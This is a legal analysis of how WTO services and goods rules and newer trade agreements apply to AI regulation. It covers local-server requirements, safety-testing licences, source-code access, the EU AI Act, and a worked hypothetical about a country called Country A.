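Country A promised, without limits, to let foreigners supply computer services from abroad. If it requires hospital AI to run on servers in the country, a developer whose servers are all in Virginia cannot sell to its hospitals, and a challenger would call this a zero quota on hospital AI supplied from foreign servers. The developer could build a data centre in Country A, but that does not help Country A's case much, because members make commitments mode by mode, and access under mode 3 does not replace the access promised under mode 1. Nor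 does it help much that shops and households may still buy from abroad. The panel read a full commitment as covering every service in the sector and every means of delivery, so it seems unlikely that a member could bar supply from abroad to whole groups of customers.

Country A would reply that it has set no cap. Any number of foreign companies may serve any number of hospitals and produce unlimited output, provided the servers are in Country A. The US statutes left an Antiguan casino no lawful way to take an American's bet online, whereas hospital AI remains legal in Country A and the law only regulates how suppliers deliver it. A foreign company could rent servers there and do the engineering, updates and billing from home, so some cross-border supply would continue. A treaty footnote also helps Country A a little, because it excludes measures that "limit inputs for the supply of services"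 from paragraph (c), and a server is arguably an input. However, the footnote does not apply to paragraph (a).

The Appellate Body did not rule out this reply, since it said it was "neither necessary nor appropriate" to draw a general line between limits on quantity and rules about quality. One sensible test is whether a supplier can comply from where it is. A developer in Virginia can encrypt patient records, accept audits and report incidents within hours while serving hospitals in Country A from Virginia, but it can't keep serving them from there if it has to move its servers to Country A.

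Under that test, a server rule alone is a close case, because a foreign company that rents local machines keeps part of its cross-border business. Part (b) is a clearer case, because its subsidiary requirement stops the foreign company from selling to hospitals from home even if it rents local machines. Together the two requirements probably amount to a quota of zero in mode 1. Even if they did not, the subsidiary requirement would likely breach paragraph (e).

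The choice of whom to penalise might save part of the bill. Four of the US state laws in the gambling dispute punished gamblers rather than casinos. The panel found that Antigua had not shown that these laws breached paragraphs (a) and (c), because they restricted consumers and not suppliers. The Appellate Body left that point undecided, holding that the panel should not have ruled on the state laws at all because Antigua had not made out its case against them. Country A's bill covers AI that hospitals and banks use, so if only these users faced penalties, Country A could argue that it had restricted customers. But the foreign developer loses the same sale whoever pays the fine, so a panel might not accept that argument.

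### Equal treatment for services from abroad

National treatment covers "all measures affecting the supply of services", so it applies to a server rule whether or not the rule is a quota, and whether it binds the hospital or the developer. A national treatment claim against the server rule follows the same two steps as one against the levy. The panel in the Canadian car case found services alike regardless of where suppliers performed them, so distance from the hospital probably would not make the foreign developer unlike its rival.

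Less favourable treatment should be fairly easy to show. Suppose that domestic suppliers already make 80% of their sales to banks and hospitals from local servers, while foreign suppliers make only 5% of theirs that way. An identically worded rule would then barely affect domestic suppliers but force foreign suppliers to rebuild their business. Country A could point to domestic start-ups that rent foreign cloud services and would also have to move. This argument gets stronger the more such start-ups there are, but in this example there are too few. Country A could also argue that distance is an inherent disadvantage of being foreign, for which the treaty requires no compensation. But distance delays an AI supplier's service by only a few milliseconds, and the supplier's $13 million cost comes from the law.

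Ownership rules are easier to challenge because they explicitly distinguish companies by origin. Even a neutrally worded rule can come close to doing this, as Europe shows. The European Commission says three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers hold 15%. Level 2 of its framework would accept foreign-controlled companies if they could prevent foreign authorities from accessing customers' data. However, the US Cloud Act can compel American companies to hand over data they host. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said this made the stricter requirements "difficult to reach", as quoted by Jones Day. Outside public purchasing, a challenger would cite her remark as evidence of who the rule was expected to exclude.

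The requirement to appoint a representative applies only to foreign suppliers, since domestic ones already have an address where the regulator can reach them. Article XVII lets governments treat foreign suppliers differently in form as long as the difference does not put them at a competitive disadvantage. For a developer with billions in revenue, paying someone to keep documents in Brussels will not determine whether it wins a sale. A very small supplier might have a stronger complaint, because the expense would be larger relative to its revenue.

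### The telecommunications annex

Section 5(c) of the GATS Annex on Telecommunications requires members to ensure that foreign service suppliers can use public telecommunications networks "for the movement of information within and across borders" and for access to information stored in any member's territory. This obligation applies only to services the member has committed to in its schedule, so it would help a supplier of computer services to Country A but not a supplier of legal advice.

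A challenger would read the sentence as a right to send data abroad, because a developer cannot use the network to bring a hospital's records to its model if those records may not leave the country. Country A would read it as a right to use the network on fair terms. Under that narrower reading, the annex stops a telephone monopoly from cutting off a foreign bank's data line, but it does not decide what information a hospital may send over the network. No WTO panel has applied the sentence to a data-storage rule. The narrower reading fits the annex's subject, but it does not easily account for the words "across borders" or for the exception in section 5(d). That exception lets members take measures necessary for the security and confidentiality of messages, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. A government would seldom need it to defend a privacy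 law if the annex covered only access to cables.

Banks may have a further argument. Some members, including the EU and the United States but not Country A, made their financial commitments under an Understanding that forbids measures preventing financial companies from transferring or processing data they need for ordinary business. The Understanding still allows privacy rules.

### When the government is the customer

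Article XIII of the GATS exempts government purchasing only if the buyer is a governmental agency, buys for governmental purposes, and does not intend to resell the service or use it in supplying services for commercial sale. A tax office that buys a model to answer taxpayers' questions meets these conditions, but a state-owned bank that uses the same model to sell mortgages does not.

The exemption covers only most-favoured-nation treatment, market access and national treatment, so it does not expressly set aside the telecommunications annex. Many governments have also accepted further limits by joining the Agreement on Government Procurement, a separate WTO treaty that opens listed purchases to suppliers from the other parties. The EU and the United States both belong to it. The European Commission therefore needs a defence for its framework, even though the framework applies mainly to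 public bodies. Its proposal relies on the agreement's exception for measures necessary to protect public morals, order or safety, and describes espionage, sabotage and dependence on foreign cloud companies as threats to public order.

Some critics think the framework is too weak to exclude many foreign companies. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, and note that level 2 would leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American providers. A separate preference for European content would also be modest. The proposal suggests giving it at most 15 of the 120 points in a tender, so a foreign bidder with none of those points would have to outscore a rival with all 15 by more than 15 points on the remaining 105.

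The trade risk grows if the rules extend to private buyers. Simmons & Simmons says that a provider would not need any assurance level just to operate in the EU. But the proposal would let private companies in sectors such as energy, health and transport carry out the same risk assessments, and Inside Global Tech notes that the Commission could later require entities in certain sectors to do so. Article XIII does not cover a private hospital's purchases, so if the law required the hospital to buy only from level 3 providers, that requirement would be subject to whatever GATS commitments the EU has made on cloud services.

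Level 3 would then raise a most-favoured-nation problem even without any commitments. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* lists the conditions for recognising a foreign country, which include data protection that the EU judges adequate and equal access for EU companies to that country's public cloud contracts. The data condition concerns the risk, but the access condition demands reciprocity, and a member may not make most-favoured-nation treatment of like suppliers depend on reciprocity. This duty does not apply to public purchases, which GATS Article XIII exempts.

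### What newer trade agreements say about servers

Some newer trade agreements directly address whether a government may dictate where servers are located, so a challenger need not argue about quotas of zero. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, counted 214 regional trade agreements with digital trade provisions as of November 2023. Only five had clauses specifically on AI, and these mostly encourage governments to cooperate and consider shared principles. The clauses that could defeat a local-hosting rule are those on data, and the best known are in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain has also joined, and the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada.

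| Agreement | Moving data abroad | Local servers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Articles 14.11 and 14.13 | Governments must allow it for business purposes | A government may not require them as a condition of doing business | Legitimate public policy aims, if the restriction goes no further than required; public procurement; government information |
| USMCA, Articles 19.11 and 19.12 | Governments may not prohibit or restrict it | The same ban | The public policy exception covers data flows but not servers; general exceptions cover both; public procurement; government information |
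| EU–UK agreement, Articles 201 and 202 | Neither side may forbid storage or processing in the other's territory | Neither side may require local servers or local storage | Privacy laws that allow transfers under generally applicable conditions; general exceptions |
| US–Malaysia agreement on reciprocal trade, signed October 2025, Article 3.2 | Malaysia must ensure transfers across "trusted borders" | The article does not mention them | Transfers are subject to "appropriate protections" |

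The CPTPP lets a government defend a local server rule with any legitimate public policy aim, which is broader than the list of aims in the GATS. The USMCA's article on servers has no such exception, so a government must rely on the general exceptions, such as those for public morals, health and privacy. Under the USMCA's separate rules for financial companies, a regulator may require local servers only if it lacks immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to data held abroad. This addresses the usual reason for such rules, which is to secure regulators' access to data.

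The EU's wording is the most detailed. It also forbids a party to restrict data flows by requiring the use of computing facilities that are certified or approved in its own territory. This clause could matter to British cloud companies if the EU extended its assurance levels to private buyers. The privacy exception reflects the EU's long-standing refusal to let trade agreements limit data protection law.

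The Malaysian text comes from a newer kind of agreement, which the United States has used to settle tariffs and digital rules together. Hebous and colleagues devote an annex to these agreements' digital provisions. Malaysia's data obligations to the United States are vaguer than the CPTPP's and are not reciprocal. However, the same article forbids Malaysia to discriminate against US digital services. An American supplier might find that ban more useful against a local-server rule than the phrase about trusted borders.

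The E-Commerce Agreement has no binding clause on the free flow of data, the location of servers or source code, so it would not fill the gap for other governments. The United States had backed such clauses for years but withdrew its support in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate at home. A government could therefore accept the agreement, give up customs duties on electronic transmissions and, if its other treaties allow, still require every AI model to run within its borders.

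### Country A's hospitals, banks and ministries

Country A has not joined the procurement agreement. Suppose that foreign suppliers sell $1.5 billion of access to models each year to the customers that part (b) covers, all of it from abroad:

| Customer | Foreign sales | Does Article XIII exempt the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries and agencies | $400m | Yes |
| Public hospitals that treat patients free of charge | $200m | Probably |
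| Private hospitals | $300m | No |
| Banks | $600m | No |

The GATS therefore leaves Country A largely free to require local servers and subsidiaries for about $600 million of these sales. The other $900 million, or 60%, is open to challenge under both the market access and national treatment rules. If the public hospitals charged their patients, a challenger could argue that they used AI in supplying services for commercial sale, and the exposed sales would rise to $1.1 billion, or 73%.

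The foreign developer earns its $150 million from private hospitals, so its government has a strong case. It would challenge the subsidiary requirement under paragraph (e), then the two requirements together as a quota of zero. It would also claim a breach of national treatment, in case the panel preferred the critics' view of the gambling ruling. The same arguments apply to banks. Country A might say that its financial regulator needs to inspect the systems banks rely on, but that reason for the rule belongs under the exceptions.

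A foreign company selling finished diagnoses from abroad has neither claim, because Country A left medical services unbound in mode 1. It has a stronger case if it has a branch in Country A. Country A opened medical services in mode 3 without limits, and a branch is a commercial presence, so forcing the company to replace the branch with a subsidiary would breach paragraph (e). Part (b) treats all foreign countries alike, so the most-favoured-nation risk is low unless Country A starts recognising some countries' servers as safe.

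Suppose that Country A and the developer's home country both belong to the CPTPP. The agreement's digital chapter does not cover the ministries' purchases. For private hospitals, the local hosting rule is a much clearer breach than under the GATS, so the next question is whether Country A needs local servers to protect patients or whether encryption and audits would be enough. The position for banks is less clear. The CPTPP's server clause does not protect financial institutions, so a bank could not rely on it, but an AI developer that sells to banks is not a financial institution and probably could. The subsidiary requirement would breach Article 10.6, which bars parties from making a foreign supplier set up an office or company as a condition of selling across the border, unless Country A had listed the requirement as an exception in its annexes to the agreement.

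## Testing licences, safety tests and access to source code

Part (c) of Country A's bill bars every model above the training threshold from the market until it passes a test at a local laboratory. The test could be unlawful even though it applies to domestic and foreign developers alike, because trade rules also limit how burdensome a safety condition may be, how officials apply it and what they may ask to see. The rules for a model sold as a service differ from those for the same model inside a robot.

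### What safety laws now require

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares nine sets of safety conditions as of June 2026. Six are US state laws and bills. The others are the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine would have developers write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. They agree less about the rest:

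| Condition | Where it appears | What it means for a foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and risk assessment | All nine | Much of one document can serve several countries |
| Incident reports | Most, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days | Staff must track a different deadline in each place |
| Outside testing | Compulsory in Illinois's new law and a Michigan bill, and with exceptions in the EU code; California and New York dropped it | Cost and delay, multiplied if each country insists on its own tester |
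| Ability to shut a model down completely | Only California's vetoed S.B. 1047 | The developer must keep control of copies abroad |

Licences are not among the recurring measures, although OpenAI advocated them in 2023. Most of the conditions in the table let a developer keep selling while it complies. Country A's test does not, so it is closer to a licence than to New York's disclosure rules.

### Article VI and the burden of a test

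A safety test for a service is normally domestic regulation, which Article VI of the GATS covers. The panel in the US gambling dispute treated licences and standards under Article VI as separate from quotas under Article XVI. A test is a standard if a developer in Virginia can pass it without moving anything to Country A, but a test that no model could pass would amount to a ban, and a challenger would argue that it is a quota of zero.

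In sectors where a member has made commitments, Article VI requires it to administer its general measures "in a reasonable, objective and impartial manner". If a supplier needs permission, the authority must decide within a reasonable time. Country A would probably breach these rules if its laboratory tested domestic models within a month but left foreign ones waiting for a year, even if the law itself were worded fairly.

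Article VI:5 covers the content of licences and technical standards. A challenger has to prove all of the following:

1. The requirement nullifies or impairs a commitment that the member has made.
2. Its criteria are not objective and transparent, or it is more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service, or it is a licensing procedure that in itself restricts supply.
3. Nobody could reasonably have expected it of that member when the member made the commitment.

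The GATS does not define a technical standard. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, borrows a definition from WTO negotiations. The definition covers both the characteristics of a service and how it is supplied, so it is broad enough to include a rule that humans must be able to oversee an AI system, and probably Country A's test. A standard written by a private company would fall outside the GATS, as Soprana notes in her 2022 thesis, unless a government made it compulsory.

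The phrase "quality of the service" is a poor fit for AI safety. The state bills that CSIS compares are mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, whose victims are usually not the customer. On a literal reading, a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a nerve agent provides that customer with a high-quality service. Testing for such dangers then adds nothing to quality, so any burden it imposes is more than necessary. A WTO Secretariat note that Soprana cites supports a wider reading, because it includes health, safety and environmental conditions among the things that service standards cover, and environmental rules protect many people who never bought the service. A panel would probably take the wider view, since many ordinary safety rules would be unnecessarily burdensome under the literal one.

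The third condition is just as uncertain. Soprana points out that it is unclear how much negotiators in the 1990s and early 2000s knew about AI, and so what regulation they could have expected. A challenger would argue that nobody foresaw laboratories testing language models, but would also need the panel to accept that an old commitment on "data processing" covers those models because members knew technology would change. By that reasoning, members should also have expected governments to regulate the new technology.

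Under Article VI:5, panels must also take account of international standards that the member applies. According to Soprana, this does not oblige a government to follow such standards, and the GATS does not specify whether following them creates any presumption in the government's favour.

The 2021 disciplines on domestic regulation add procedural requirements for the members that accepted them, including the United States, the EU, China and Japan but not India or South Africa. In the sectors a participant has opened, its criteria for authorising suppliers must be objective and transparent, and its procedures must be impartial and give applicants an adequate chance to show that they qualify. Authorities should, as far as practicable, give applicants a timetable and explain a refusal. The participants left out a general necessity test, which some governments had long resisted. A developer could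 therefore use these disciplines to challenge a secret pass mark more easily than an expensive test.

### Accepting another country's tests

A developer that has passed a test at home will ask Country A to accept the result. GATS Article VII allows a member to recognise licences or certificates granted, or requirements met, in a particular country, by agreement or on its own initiative. The member does not have to recognise those from every other country.

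Suppose Country A accepts test results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by mid-2026 had agreements to evaluate models from five developers before release, according to CSIS. If Country A does this through an agreement with the United States, it must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable agreement. If it acts alone, it must let any other member show that its tests deserve the same treatment. Country A may refuse to recognise a weaker test, but it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries.

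Article VII may not cover safety tests, because it is about authorising, licensing or certifying "services suppliers", while a safety test is used to approve a model. If a panel held that Article VII did not apply, Country A would still owe most-favoured-nation treatment but would lack the express permission to be selective. Country A could lower that risk by making the test result part of the developer's own authorisation to supply.

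Trade agreements have so far done little to establish mutual recognition of AI standards, which Li and Tanita argue would make it cheaper for companies to enter new markets. They say the digital agreement between Britain and Singapore only encourages joint deployment and "test-bedding" of AI.

### AI inside goods

The TBT Agreement applies to a hospital robot, a car or any other product that contains an AI model. Governments already notify and discuss AI rules in its Geneva committee, where the EU notified its draft AI Act in 2021. But Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, treats it as an open question whether AI fits the agreement. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as "product safety legislation at heart", which supports applying the TBT Agreement to it. However, the agreement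 covers only goods, and neither the EU's notification nor this description establishes that a chatbot is one.

The agreement distinguishes technical regulations, which are compulsory rules on a product's characteristics or related production methods, from voluntary standards. Conformity assessment means the tests and inspections that check whether a product complies. The main duties are these:

| Provision | What a government must do |
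|---|---|
| Article 2.1 | Treat imports no less favourably than like products from home or from other countries |
| Article 2.2 | Restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks if it fails to achieve that aim |
| Articles 2.4 and 2.5 | Base its rules on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate; rules that follow them for a listed aim, such as safety, enjoy a presumption that they are not an unnecessary obstacle |
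| Article 2.9 | Notify a draft and take comments, if no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from it, and trade may suffer significantly |
| Articles 5 and 6 | Make testing no stricter than necessary, and accept foreign results whenever possible if they give equivalent assurance |

A rule requiring a robot's model to refuse certain instructions clearly concerns a product characteristic. A compute threshold is a less clear case, because it concerns how the developer made the model. Country A would argue that training compute is a related production method, since larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. The laboratory's pass mark would be the stronger ground for calling the clause a technical regulation.

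The presumption in Article 2.5 is valuable because the challenger then has to prove that the rule is an unnecessary obstacle, but so far it is hard to use for AI. Azevedo counted 31 published standards and 36 in preparation from the main joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two big international standards bodies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and says that companies do not know which to follow. Many of these standards cover how a company organises its risk management and don't set a pass mark for tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

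A small group of friendly governments could agree on such a mark faster, but the mark might not qualify as an international standard. In the tuna dispute described below, the Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The dolphin-protection agreement that Mexico relied on admitted new parties only by invitation, so its standards did not count as international standards. A group of national AI safety institutes that admitted members only by invitation would have the same problem.

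### When a distinction may hurt imports

Almost every safety rule burdens some products more than others, and the more burdened products are often foreign. Two US disputes show when the TBT Agreement allows this.

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove and cherry, because they attract young smokers, but exempted menthol. Nearly all the clove cigarettes on the US market came from Indonesia, while most menthol cigarettes were American. In *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the Appellate Body found that clove and menthol cigarettes were like products. It then considered whether the harm to imports came exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction, by examining whether the ban was even-handed in its design and operation.

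Menthol hides the harshness of tobacco just as clove does, so the aim of protecting the young was no reason to ban clove cigarettes and allow menthol ones. The United States replied that a menthol ban would send millions of smokers to doctors with withdrawal symptoms and create a black market. The Appellate Body was unconvinced, because smokers are addicted to nicotine and ordinary cigarettes would remain on sale. It also ruled against the United States for giving exporters three months to adapt, holding that governments should normally allow at least six.

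The tuna dispute ended differently, with a win for the United States. US rules denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by encircling dolphins, a method much of Mexico's fleet used in the eastern Pacific. In *US – Tuna II* (2012), the Appellate Body accepted that this method was especially dangerous to dolphins. But the rules did too little about dolphins killed by other methods in other oceans, so their strictness did not match the risk. The United States changed the rules and lost again in 2015. It then imposed tougher certification and tracking wherever the danger was high. In 2018 the Appellate Body found that the rules matched the risk, although much Mexican tuna still could not carry the label.

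A government can therefore keep a distinction that hurts imports if the distinction closely follows the risk and applies to domestic products that pose the same risk. For robots, the government can use this argument to show that there is no breach. For a chatbot, it can use the argument only under the exceptions, because the Appellate Body does not consider a measure's purpose when it tests for discrimination under the GATS.

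### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the only large AI safety law that scholars have tested against both the GATS and the TBT Agreement. It bans some practices, puts conditions on high-risk systems and imposes lighter duties on others. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, concentrates on the bans and finds that they could conflict with both agreements by restricting market access and discriminating between like AI-powered goods and services. These include bans on AI that manipulates vulnerable groups and on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.

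The market access claim follows from the gambling ruling in any sector the EU has opened without limits. The discrimination claim is harder, because European companies may not sell these systems either. A challenger would need to find a lawful service that competes with a banned one, such as a score that a human analyst compiles, and show that the lawful version is mostly European. Soprana's thesis casts some doubt on that comparison, since it suggests that an AI translator and a human one might not be like suppliers even if their translations were alike.

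Whether a ban on goods sets a product characteristic depends on its wording. A ban on toys that exploit children's vulnerabilities resembles the ban on clove cigarettes, since it defines what the product must not do. Other bans depend on where the customer uses the system, which looks less like a product characteristic.

Sekine's argument also covers the high-risk rules, which require importers to check that the provider has completed the required assessment, prepared the technical documents, attached the EU's conformity mark and appointed a representative. Sekine suggests that the Act may infringe Article XVI whenever its restrictions keep certain AI services off the market. That is plausible for the outright bans but goes too far for the high-risk rules, because a supplier that meets the conditions may sell as much as it likes. If every unmet condition were treated as a quota, Article VI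 would cover very little. Sekine's other claim is stronger against the high-risk rules: they are technical standards that might be more burdensome than necessary.

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value, as Soprana's thesis reports. This may understate the burden on a foreign supplier, which may also lose months of sales and may already have paid for similar checks at home.

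Her thesis also shows that exposure differs between EU states. The EU classes AI that assesses school pupils as high-risk, and most member states have committed to opening secondary education fully to supply from abroad. Cyprus, Finland, Malta and Sweden have made no such commitment. The same rule could therefore put Italy in breach but not Finland.

The thesis examined the 2021 draft of the law. The final version added bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, on sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data, on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, and on some predictive policing. These bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission has published non-binding guidelines on them, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples such as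 software that tracks call-centre workers' anger and systems that monitor pupils' attention. Companies could sell such products across borders in the ordinary way, so the added bans are more likely to lead to an actual complaint than the ban on social scoring.

The bans are also rigid. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes the Act as presuming that these practices currently have no lawful beneficial use, and as allowing no proof to the contrary. A supplier of emotion-recognition software cannot avoid the ban by showing that its own product is harmless, and a challenger would propose case-by-case approval as a less restrictive alternative. The high-risk rules are less settled. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of them, so a challenger would have to check which obligations apply on the day it requests a panel.

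Most scholars writing on the question expect the EU to have a defence. Sekine concludes that the Act can be consistent with WTO rules, but relies heavily on exceptions to reach that conclusion. In *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性*, a Chinese study of the bans under the GATS, Fang likewise finds possible breaches that the EU could justify in specific circumstances.

### Source code, weights and test access

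Source code is the text that programmers write and computers carry out. Exporters worry that a government which demands it will leak it to local rivals. Several trade agreements therefore limit such demands, though the WTO's own agreements have no such clause:

| Agreement | What it forbids | What regulators may still demand |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Requiring access to source code as a condition of import, sale or use; covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure | Changes to the code so that it complies with the law; commercial contracts may also provide for access |
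| USMCA, Article 19.16 | The same, with no mass-market limit, and also for algorithms "expressed in that source code" | Access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure |
| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | Requiring access to source code | Access for courts and competition authorities, and for regulators protecting the safety of users online; exceptions can cover certification |

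These clauses matter less to AI safety than they first appear to, since a regulator who gave up access to source code but kept the right to test would lose little. A regulator cannot learn how a large language model will behave by reading the code that runs it, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights learned in training. Even its developers often cannot explain a particular answer.

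It is unclear whether the clauses protect model weights. No programmer wrote the weights, and they are not source code in the ordinary sense. The USMCA's reference to algorithms does not obviously help a developer, since a model's learned procedure is in the weights and the code only loads and multiplies them. A developer would argue that the clauses exist to protect valuable secrets from forced transfer, and that weights are now a software company's most valuable secret. This is a strong policy argument, but a panel would have to read a technical term broadly when the parties could have widened it themselves, as the USMCA's negotiators did by adding algorithms.

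Access for testing is easier than access to source code. A laboratory that sends a model questions and records the answers sees none of the code and no more of the weights than a paying customer does. Deeper tests may require the laboratory to retrain the model or remove its safeguards to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The laboratory can do this on the developer's own machines, without taking the weights away.

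The WTO's intellectual property agreement also requires members to protect undisclosed information, whatever it is called, against acquisition "contrary to honest commercial practices", but it does not clearly define when a regulator's demand is improper. For goods, the TBT Agreement allows testers to request only the information they need and requires them to keep it confidential.

The EU AI Act makes access to source code a last resort. Market surveillance authorities may demand the code of a high-risk system only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted testing and document checks or found them insufficient. This approach would be easier to defend under trade law than a rule that every developer must file its code before selling.

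### Country A's laboratory

In this illustration, twelve foreign models need testing when Country A's law takes effect, and the country's only accredited laboratory can test six a year. The government is considering an amendment to accept four foreign laboratories with the same capacity.

| | Local laboratory only | Foreign laboratories accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a year | 6 | 30 |
| Wait for the last of the twelve models | 24 months | About 5 months |
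| Sales that a developer earning $150m a year loses if it is last | $300m | About $60m |

The local-only rule costs the last developer in the queue far more than the $3 million annual levy did. Its domestic rival in the hospital market keeps selling during the delay because its model is below the threshold. The foreign developer's government would argue that the queue makes the procedure itself a restriction on supply, contrary to the criteria in Article VI. It would also argue that the procedure breaches national treatment because the delay falls almost entirely on foreign suppliers.

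Country A might reply that it can inspect and punish a laboratory on its own territory but not one in Virginia, and that a foreign laboratory may depend on the developers it tests. Both concerns are valid, but Country A could address them by accrediting foreign laboratories against its own criteria, auditing them and repeating a sample of their tests. For robots, the TBT Agreement strengthens the case for this alternative because it requires Country A to accept equivalent foreign results whenever possible. It also encourages Country A to let foreign laboratories take part in its testing, but does not oblige it to accredit them. The GATS has no general duty to accept foreign results, so a chatbot supplier would have to base its case on the burden of the test and the discrimination.

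The compute threshold would also fall more heavily on foreign suppliers. In the illustration, it would cover 90% of their AI revenue and 10% of domestic suppliers', as with a levy triggered by compute. Real thresholds can be just as uneven. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, all from the American companies xAI and OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers often do not publish their training figures.

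A numerical threshold is objective in the sense that officials cannot adjust it to favour particular companies. It probably satisfies Article VI if the law explains how to count, including in awkward cases such as a small model trained on a large one's answers. But objective criteria can still discriminate in practice, as they did in the WTO dispute over banana importers, so a national treatment claim would still be possible.

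In the case of robots, the comparison with menthol is awkward for Country A. When California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, he warned, in a passage that CSIS quotes, that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". If Country A's own companies build such models and its law exempts them, they are in the same position as the American menthol makers. Country A could borrow from the EU, whose AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold. If Country A used such a power against domestic models that failed a short screening test, and excused large models that proved harmless, it would match the strictness of its rules to the risk, as the US did in its final tuna rules.

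The bill lets the laboratory set the pass mark, which is its most avoidable weakness. Developers cannot prepare for an unpublished standard, and a challenger would argue that the criteria are not transparent. Country A should also specify what the laboratory may see. If Country A and the developer's home country both belong to the CPTPP, requiring source code before any sale would probably breach Article 14.17 for a model on general sale, unless an exception applied. The USMCA's wording allows a regulatory body access to source code for a specific examination. Country A could argue that testing one named model qualifies, but a private laboratory might not count as a regulatory body. Testing through the developer's own systems would avoid both arguments.

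### A ban on everyone

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would impose a safety condition that no supplier could satisfy. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law.

If such a ban also applies to American companies, a foreign company cannot complain that domestic rivals are favoured. Article VI's test of burden does not apply either, because there is no standard to meet. But if the system falls within a service that the United States has opened without limits, the ban counts as a quota of zero under the gambling ruling, and the government needs an exception to defend it. For a robot that contains the same system, the ban would be judged under the TBT Agreement, much as the ban on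 flavours was. It would be lawful without any exception if it were even-handed and no stricter than necessary for its aim.

A ban on superintelligence would give exporters little to complain about while nobody sells it. The list of precursor traits matters more, because if it covered models already on sale, the ban would end existing trade. A ban only on training within the United States would probably not affect foreign suppliers, but Americans could still buy the same system from abroad. If Congress closed that gap by blocking AI from countries without a similar ban, it would treat suppliers differently according to their governments' laws, and those countries could bring a most-favoured-nation claim.

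## Defending a measure on grounds of public morals, public order or human life

Country A would probably lose on part of each of its three measures if a panel applied only the main rules. Article XIV of the GATS could still justify a measure that serves a listed aim and passes two further tests. *General exceptions under the GATS* (Delimatsis and Gargne, 2020) presents Article XIV as a balance between trade obligations and non-economic goals such as health and safety.

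The government has to justify whatever caused the breach, which may be only one feature of the law. In the Argentine tax dispute, Panama complained that the panel had found one aspect of Argentina's rules discriminatory and excused another. The WTO Appellate Body concluded that the panel had considered the same aspects in both findings. To defend its levy, Country A therefore has to explain why protecting people requires thresholds that spare most domestic revenue and hardly any foreign revenue, not just prove that AI needs a regulator.

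The sequence comes mainly from the US gambling dispute:

| Step | Question for the panel | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Does the measure address an aim listed in Article XIV? | The defending government |
| Necessity | Is the measure important and effective enough to justify its cost to trade? | The defending government |
| Alternatives | Would a less restrictive measure protect people as well? | The challenger names one; the government must then show why it is not reasonably available |
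| Chapeau | Does the government apply the measure without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, and not as a disguised trade restriction? | The defending government, after which the challenger may rebut |

The WTO's Appellate Body thought it impracticable to require a government to rule out every conceivable alternative in advance. A challenger that proposes no alternative makes the measure much easier to defend, as Panama found.

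### The aims on the list

The treaty does not define public morals. The gambling panel took the phrase to mean "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community or nation maintains, and accepted that these vary between countries and over time. WTO judges have since accepted a wide range of concerns as matters of public morals. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), a chapter on AI and data rules, lists Chinese censorship, animal welfare in Europe, Brazil's digital divide and money laundering in Colombia. In the dispute over Europe's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body did not require the EU to identify a specific risk to its morals. The chapter argues that rules against algorithmic discrimination would also qualify, which seems right.

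The public order defence is narrower because a footnote to the WTO's services treaty allows a government to invoke it only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. In *EU – Energy Package* (2018), Russia challenged European rules on companies that run gas pipelines. The rules required authorities to check whether an operator under foreign control would endanger Europe's energy supply before certifying it, but required no such check for operators under European control. The panel accepted that a secure energy supply is a fundamental interest, but still rejected the EU's defence.

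Country A could say the same about its banks' payment systems, and few panels would deny that these systems are important. Country A would find it harder to show that a model threatens them more when it runs on a foreign server than on a local one.

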